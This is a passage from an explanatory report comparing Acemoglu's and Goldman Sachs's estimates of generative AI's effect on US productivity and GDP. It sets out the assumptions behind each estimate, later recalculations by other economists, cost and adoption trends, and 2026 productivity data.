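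In the same calculation, average wages rise by 0.8–1.0%, so a slightly larger share of national income goes to the owners of capital. Acemoglu found little change in inequality between education groups, because AI exposure is spread more evenly across the workforce than robot exposure was. The main exception is that he expected real wages to fall slightly for women with little education, especially white women born in the US.

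### New tasks, scientific discovery and harmful products

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than savings on existing ones, as they did with electricity and the internet. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault, for example, could take on more complex repairs with reliable advice from AI. He nevertheless left new tasks out. They are hard to measure, and he thought that AI companies were concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. He also expected that the most useful applications might need new policies and institutions first. "I don't think we know those yet," he said of the new tasks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

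He excluded scientific discovery for a different reason. AI had already helped to predict protein structures, but he thought large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. The model does not require these exclusions, which are judgements about the AI industry and the pace of science. The 0.66% is therefore an upper bound only on what AI saves in existing tasks. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* summarises an earlier draft, in which Acemoglu said that AI's ability to make discoveries could substantially raise the estimate. The published version mentions only a larger share of affected tasks as something that could raise it.

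Some new products may also add to GDP while making people worse off, such as addictive social media, manipulative advertising and tools for cyberattacks. Acemoglu illustrated this with a study of college students by Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, the students would pay $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to get everyone in their social network off the platform. He took this to mean that every $53 of revenue comes with a net loss to users of $19, or 36% of the revenue.

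He then added the revenue of the largest social media and online advertising companies to spending on cyberattacks and protection against them. The total was about 2% of US GDP. If AI created harmful products on that scale, GDP would appear to rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.72%. Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive". They include all of Google's revenue, for instance, although much of its advertising does not manipulate anyone.

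### Versions and later statements

Several versions of Acemoglu's figures circulate because he revised the paper in 2024. The April draft put the TFP gain at no more than 0.71%, or 0.55% after allowing for hard tasks. *Economic Policy*'s summary of the research, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives those figures. The May version lowered them to 0.66% and 0.53%, and *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, as published in *Economic Policy* (Acemoglu, 2025), keeps both.

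Acemoglu was still giving similar numbers two years later. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported a TFP gain of about 0.55%, the figure from the first draft, and a GDP gain of 1–1.5%. Acemoglu explained that automation brings large gains only when machines are much cheaper or better than people. If they are only slightly better, the cost of deploying them can cancel the benefit, however widely firms adopt them.

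In July 2026 he published an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. This is close to his earlier 4.6%, but the earlier figure also included tasks in which AI only assists people, and its ten years began in 2024.

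Acemoglu accepts that AI has become more capable. In October 2026 posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he called current models' capabilities impressive and AI "potentially very important and transformative". But he objected that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. The economist Joshua Gans replied that a system could be both distorted and superintelligent.

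In November 2026, the MIT Stone Center calculator still listed Acemoglu's original inputs, including the 23% figure from computer vision and the 27% labour saving, which he based partly on an experiment with ChatGPT-3.5.

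## Which assumptions separate Goldman Sachs from Acemoglu, and what does the evidence say about each?

With the effect of extra capital taken out, Goldman's 15% rise in US labour productivity becomes a 9.2% rise in TFP, as Briggs calculated in Nathan and Grimberg's June 2024 collection. That is about 17 times Acemoglu's 0.53%. The same conversion, multiplying by labour's 62% share of output, gives a rough equivalent for McKinsey:

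| Estimate | As published | TFP gain over ten years | Region and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 15% on labour productivity | 9.2% | US, with widespread adoption |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | 0.1–0.6 points a year on productivity | About 0.6–3.8% | World, to 2040 |
| Acemoglu | 0.53% on TFP | 0.53% | US, ten years from 2024 |

Other comparisons make the range look wider. Haskel and Corrado, drawing on an earlier review, put McKinsey's estimate at 3.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year and Acemoglu's at 0.12. But the McKinsey figure is close to the top of its range for all automation technologies, not just generative AI.

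Goldman's 9.2% assumes that firms have already adopted AI widely, while Acemoglu's 0.53% covers the next ten years, whatever stage adoption has reached by then. Goldman's forecast for 2034 allows for slow adoption, and Briggs used it to compare a 6.1% gain in GDP with Acemoglu's 0.9%, a ratio of about seven. Acemoglu told Nathan that the two sides seemed to disagree more about timing than about AI's ultimate promise.

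### How Briggs divides the gap

Briggs broke the difference in TFP into steps:

| Change to Acemoglu's assumptions | Effect on TFP, percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI can do 25% of work, not 20% | +0.3 |
| Firms automate all of that work, not only the part that is profitable today | +4.3 |
| Higher cost savings | +0.9 |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
| Reallocation and new tasks | +2.4 |
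| **Total gap** | **+8.7** |

Half of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much exposed work firms will find it profitable to automate. Adding the small difference in exposure and the step for reallocation and new tasks brings the share explained to just over 80%. The other two steps account for the rest.

How much of the gap each assumption explains depends on which is changed first, because the inputs are multiplied together. Suppose that in Acemoglu's formula AI becomes profitable for all exposed tasks, instead of 23%, and labour cost savings rise from 27% to 36%, the average if the programming experiment he excluded is included. The TFP gain rises from 0.66% to about 3.8% in either order. Changing profitability first adds 2.2 percentage points, and the higher savings then add 1.0. Changing savings first adds only 0.2 points, because the savings apply to less than 5% of the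 economy, and profitability then adds 3.0. Briggs calculated both orders and took the average.

By the same arithmetic, Acemoglu's formula gives about 2.9% if every exposed task is profitable. Higher savings raise that to 3.8%, and Goldman's 25% exposure raises it to 4.8%, still only about half of 9.2%. To close the gap through savings alone, AI would have to cut the labour cost of exposed tasks by 69%.

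Briggs attributes much of the remainder to displaced workers who find new jobs, and says that Acemoglu leaves this out. This is only partly right, because Acemoglu's formula already assumes that displaced workers find other work. Saving labour raises output only if somebody uses that labour elsewhere. Reallocation adds a further gain only if the new work is more valuable than the old, but Goldman's 2023 calculation assumed that it was slightly less productive. The extra gain must therefore come from new tasks, or from savings well above 27% where AI takes over a task completely. Such savings are plausible, because the experiments behind the 27% measured people working with AI, not AI working alone.

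### The same formula with other inputs

Several economists have rerun Acemoglu's formula, or a close relative of it, and every one of them gets a larger number:

| Estimate | Exposed work | Share of it affected | Savings | TFP gain over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour costs | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
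| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour costs | 6.8% |
| OECD, for the US | 10–80%, depending on the sector | 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% of all costs | About 2.5–8.5% |

The Penn Wharton estimate, from a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is the closest to Acemoglu's. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025), Arnon counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and 42% of US jobs meet that threshold. After weighting by wages and by how much of each job AI could do, he puts exposure at 40% of labour income, twice Acemoglu's figure.

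Acemoglu and Arnon use the same GPT-4 labels but interpret them differently. One label means that AI could do 50–90% of a task, and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly half and excluded those tasks, so his 20% figure covers only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work. Arnon's interpretation is better because it follows the original definitions. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, it would double his result to about 1.3%.

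Arnon expects AI's contribution to TFP growth to peak at about 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032 and then fade as adoption slows. That would leave TFP 3.7% higher by 2075, still well below Goldman's figure. Like Acemoglu, Arnon leaves out new products and AI's effect on innovation.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, changed nearly all of Acemoglu's inputs. They took their 60% exposure figure from a study that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They raised the savings in customer service from 14% to 25% because the benefit grew over the first few months, and they kept the programming experiment that Acemoglu dropped. Their central estimate is 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, but the inputs they consider reasonable give estimates from 0.07 to 1.24. As a check, they calculated that a repeat of electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points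 a year to productivity growth, and a repeat of the American computer boom would add 0.8.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) replaced the 23% with forecasts of adoption, basing slow, medium and fast scenarios on the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones. They estimate that AI will add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the US and UK, and 0.2–0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy. They treat the 30% gain as a saving on equipment and office space as well as labour, which nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's method.

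The latest OECD paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), estimates TFP gains of up to 0.9 points a year for the US, or about 9% over a decade. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated 0.25–0.6 points a year. The new upper figure is not far below Goldman's 1.5 points, although it includes nothing for new tasks. A result as large as Goldman's therefore requires high exposure, fast adoption and large savings all at once, but not a different theory.

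### Is AI cheap enough to use?

Acemoglu called a 10% annual fall in the cost of AI "quite aggressive", but the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen far faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or by 92%. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent. Estimates vary considerably with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

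Acemoglu's 23% profitable share comes from a computer vision study that also projected how the share would change as systems became cheaper. According to Aghion and Bunel, it would reach about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year. In Acemoglu's formula, those shares give TFP gains of about 1.4% and 2.3%.

Applying Epoch's 92% directly to that projection would be a mistake, because the price of an answer is only part of what a firm pays. The firm also has to pay for connecting the model to its own data, checking the output and retraining staff. Acemoglu had made a similar point about programming and data. Briggs accepted that many exposed tasks were not yet worth automating and might not be within ten years, but argued that each further use costs very little once a firm has built an application.

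Jim Covello, Goldman's own head of global equity research, doubted in the same 2024 collection that AI would ever become cheap enough to automate much work, partly because so few companies could make the chips. The fall in the price of running a model since then is strong evidence against his view of that cost. It also suggests that the computer-vision study's figure of 23% is too low for office work, though nobody seems to have repeated the study for language models.

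Falling costs matter even for tasks that firms have already automated. Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation proceeds gradually, a firm switches from labour to a machine when the two cost the same. The firm gains only afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year across the sectors they studied. A fixed saving of 27% leaves out this later improvement, while Arnon's rising figure includes some of it.

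### Can AI do the hard tasks?

Acemoglu used medical diagnosis as an example of a task that would be hard for AI to learn and that it would perform only about as well as an average person. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

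These results contradict Acemoglu's prediction for his own example. They don't fully refute his reasoning, because a simulated case has a known answer, whereas a doctor treating a persistent cough may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Even if AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, his total would only return to 0.66%.

Better AI affects the total much more if it can take on whole pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do this by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

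A rise that large in 13 months favours Goldman's assumption that AI will take over tasks outright. It also makes a 27% saving look out of date for projects AI can finish alone. But clients still have to check which results are good enough, and freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished product, unlike much of what employees do.

Speeding up one part of a job also raises output less when other parts hold it back. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents in half the time but still has to wait for a court date. Partly for that reason, savings in real workplaces are smaller than the benchmarks might suggest. The seven workplace studies and experiments that Arnon lists show effects of roughly 10–55%, averaging about 25%. Goldman Sachs cited the same 25% average in 2024, so the two sides are close on what AI saves when it assists people.

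### How widely do firms use it?

Measures of AI adoption differ widely. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Stanford figure of 78% of businesses using AI in 2024, up from 55% the year before. Goldman counted only about 5% of US companies using generative AI in regular production in 2024. The choice of measure affects when Goldman's ten-year boom would start, because the boom begins once about half of businesses have adopted the technology. Adoption had passed that point by 2023 on the Stanford measure, but the US might not reach it by 2034 on the OECD's stricter measure, which counts regular use in core business functions.

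Individual workers have adopted generative AI faster than Acemoglu expected. Arnon finds that earlier workplace technologies, such as the personal computer, took about ten years to reach 40–50% of workers. Generative AI reached 45% in three and a half years, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues.

Much of that use is light. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", based on a survey of US executives. In November, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An estimate that treats every user as a full adopter will therefore be too high.

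### Will AI create new work?

Briggs's main evidence for new tasks is historical. Research by David Autor and colleagues found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Briggs used this research to calculate that new occupations driven by technology account for more than 85% of job growth since then. Acemoglu replied that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies people choose to build.

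The history supports Briggs better on the long run than on the next ten years. If 60% of jobs moved into new occupations over 80 years at a steady pace, about a tenth moved each decade, and that was due to all technologies combined. The 60% figure also measures jobs, not the extra output they bring.

A recent survey of executives by Baslandze and colleagues provides more direct evidence. The executives reported that AI's benefits came mainly through innovation and higher demand, and less through cost cutting. Acemoglu's formula does not include innovation, so the finding favours Goldman. But it relies on executives' own accounts, and extra demand for one firm's products may come at the expense of its competitors.

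AI's effect on research could be larger than any of this. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. It argues that productivity growth could double if deep learning merely led scientists to rely more on computing power.

Events have weakened Acemoglu's case for leaving science out of his forecast. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, citing the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof doesn't raise GDP by itself, and Aghion and Bunel note that laboratories still have to test the millions of new materials AI can propose. The discoveries have come sooner than Acemoglu expected, but they could still take more than ten years to affect output.

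### What the productivity figures show

US output per hour is growing faster than it did before ChatGPT. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compared with an average of 1.3% in the decade through 2022. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

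Economists disagree about how much of the acceleration in productivity to credit to AI. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, that newly revised data were showing signs of AI's benefits. That same month, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman saw no such relationship across the economy but found gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Carollo and colleagues think the acceleration mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, but they did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

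Productivity has risen unusually fast in the information sector, which includes software and uses AI heavily. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) treats this as a possible early sign of AI's effect. One would expect this pattern if AI were helping, but the sector also sells AI, and revenue at a fast-growing AI company can raise measured output per worker even if its customers gain nothing.

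Spending on AI also makes the GDP figures harder to interpret. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. The new equipment can raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

Executives perceive larger gains from AI at their firms than researchers can find in revenue and other records. Fortune (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers attribute this gap to a delay before the gains appear in output, and that some of them see a parallel with the mid-1990s, just before the internet boom showed up in the data. The delay is a reasonable explanation, but executives may also be overestimating the gains.

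Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and Goldman forecasts that it will add 0.1 points to GDP growth in 2027. Productivity growth has risen by about eight times that much since the decade through 2022, so other causes could easily make an effect that small undetectable.
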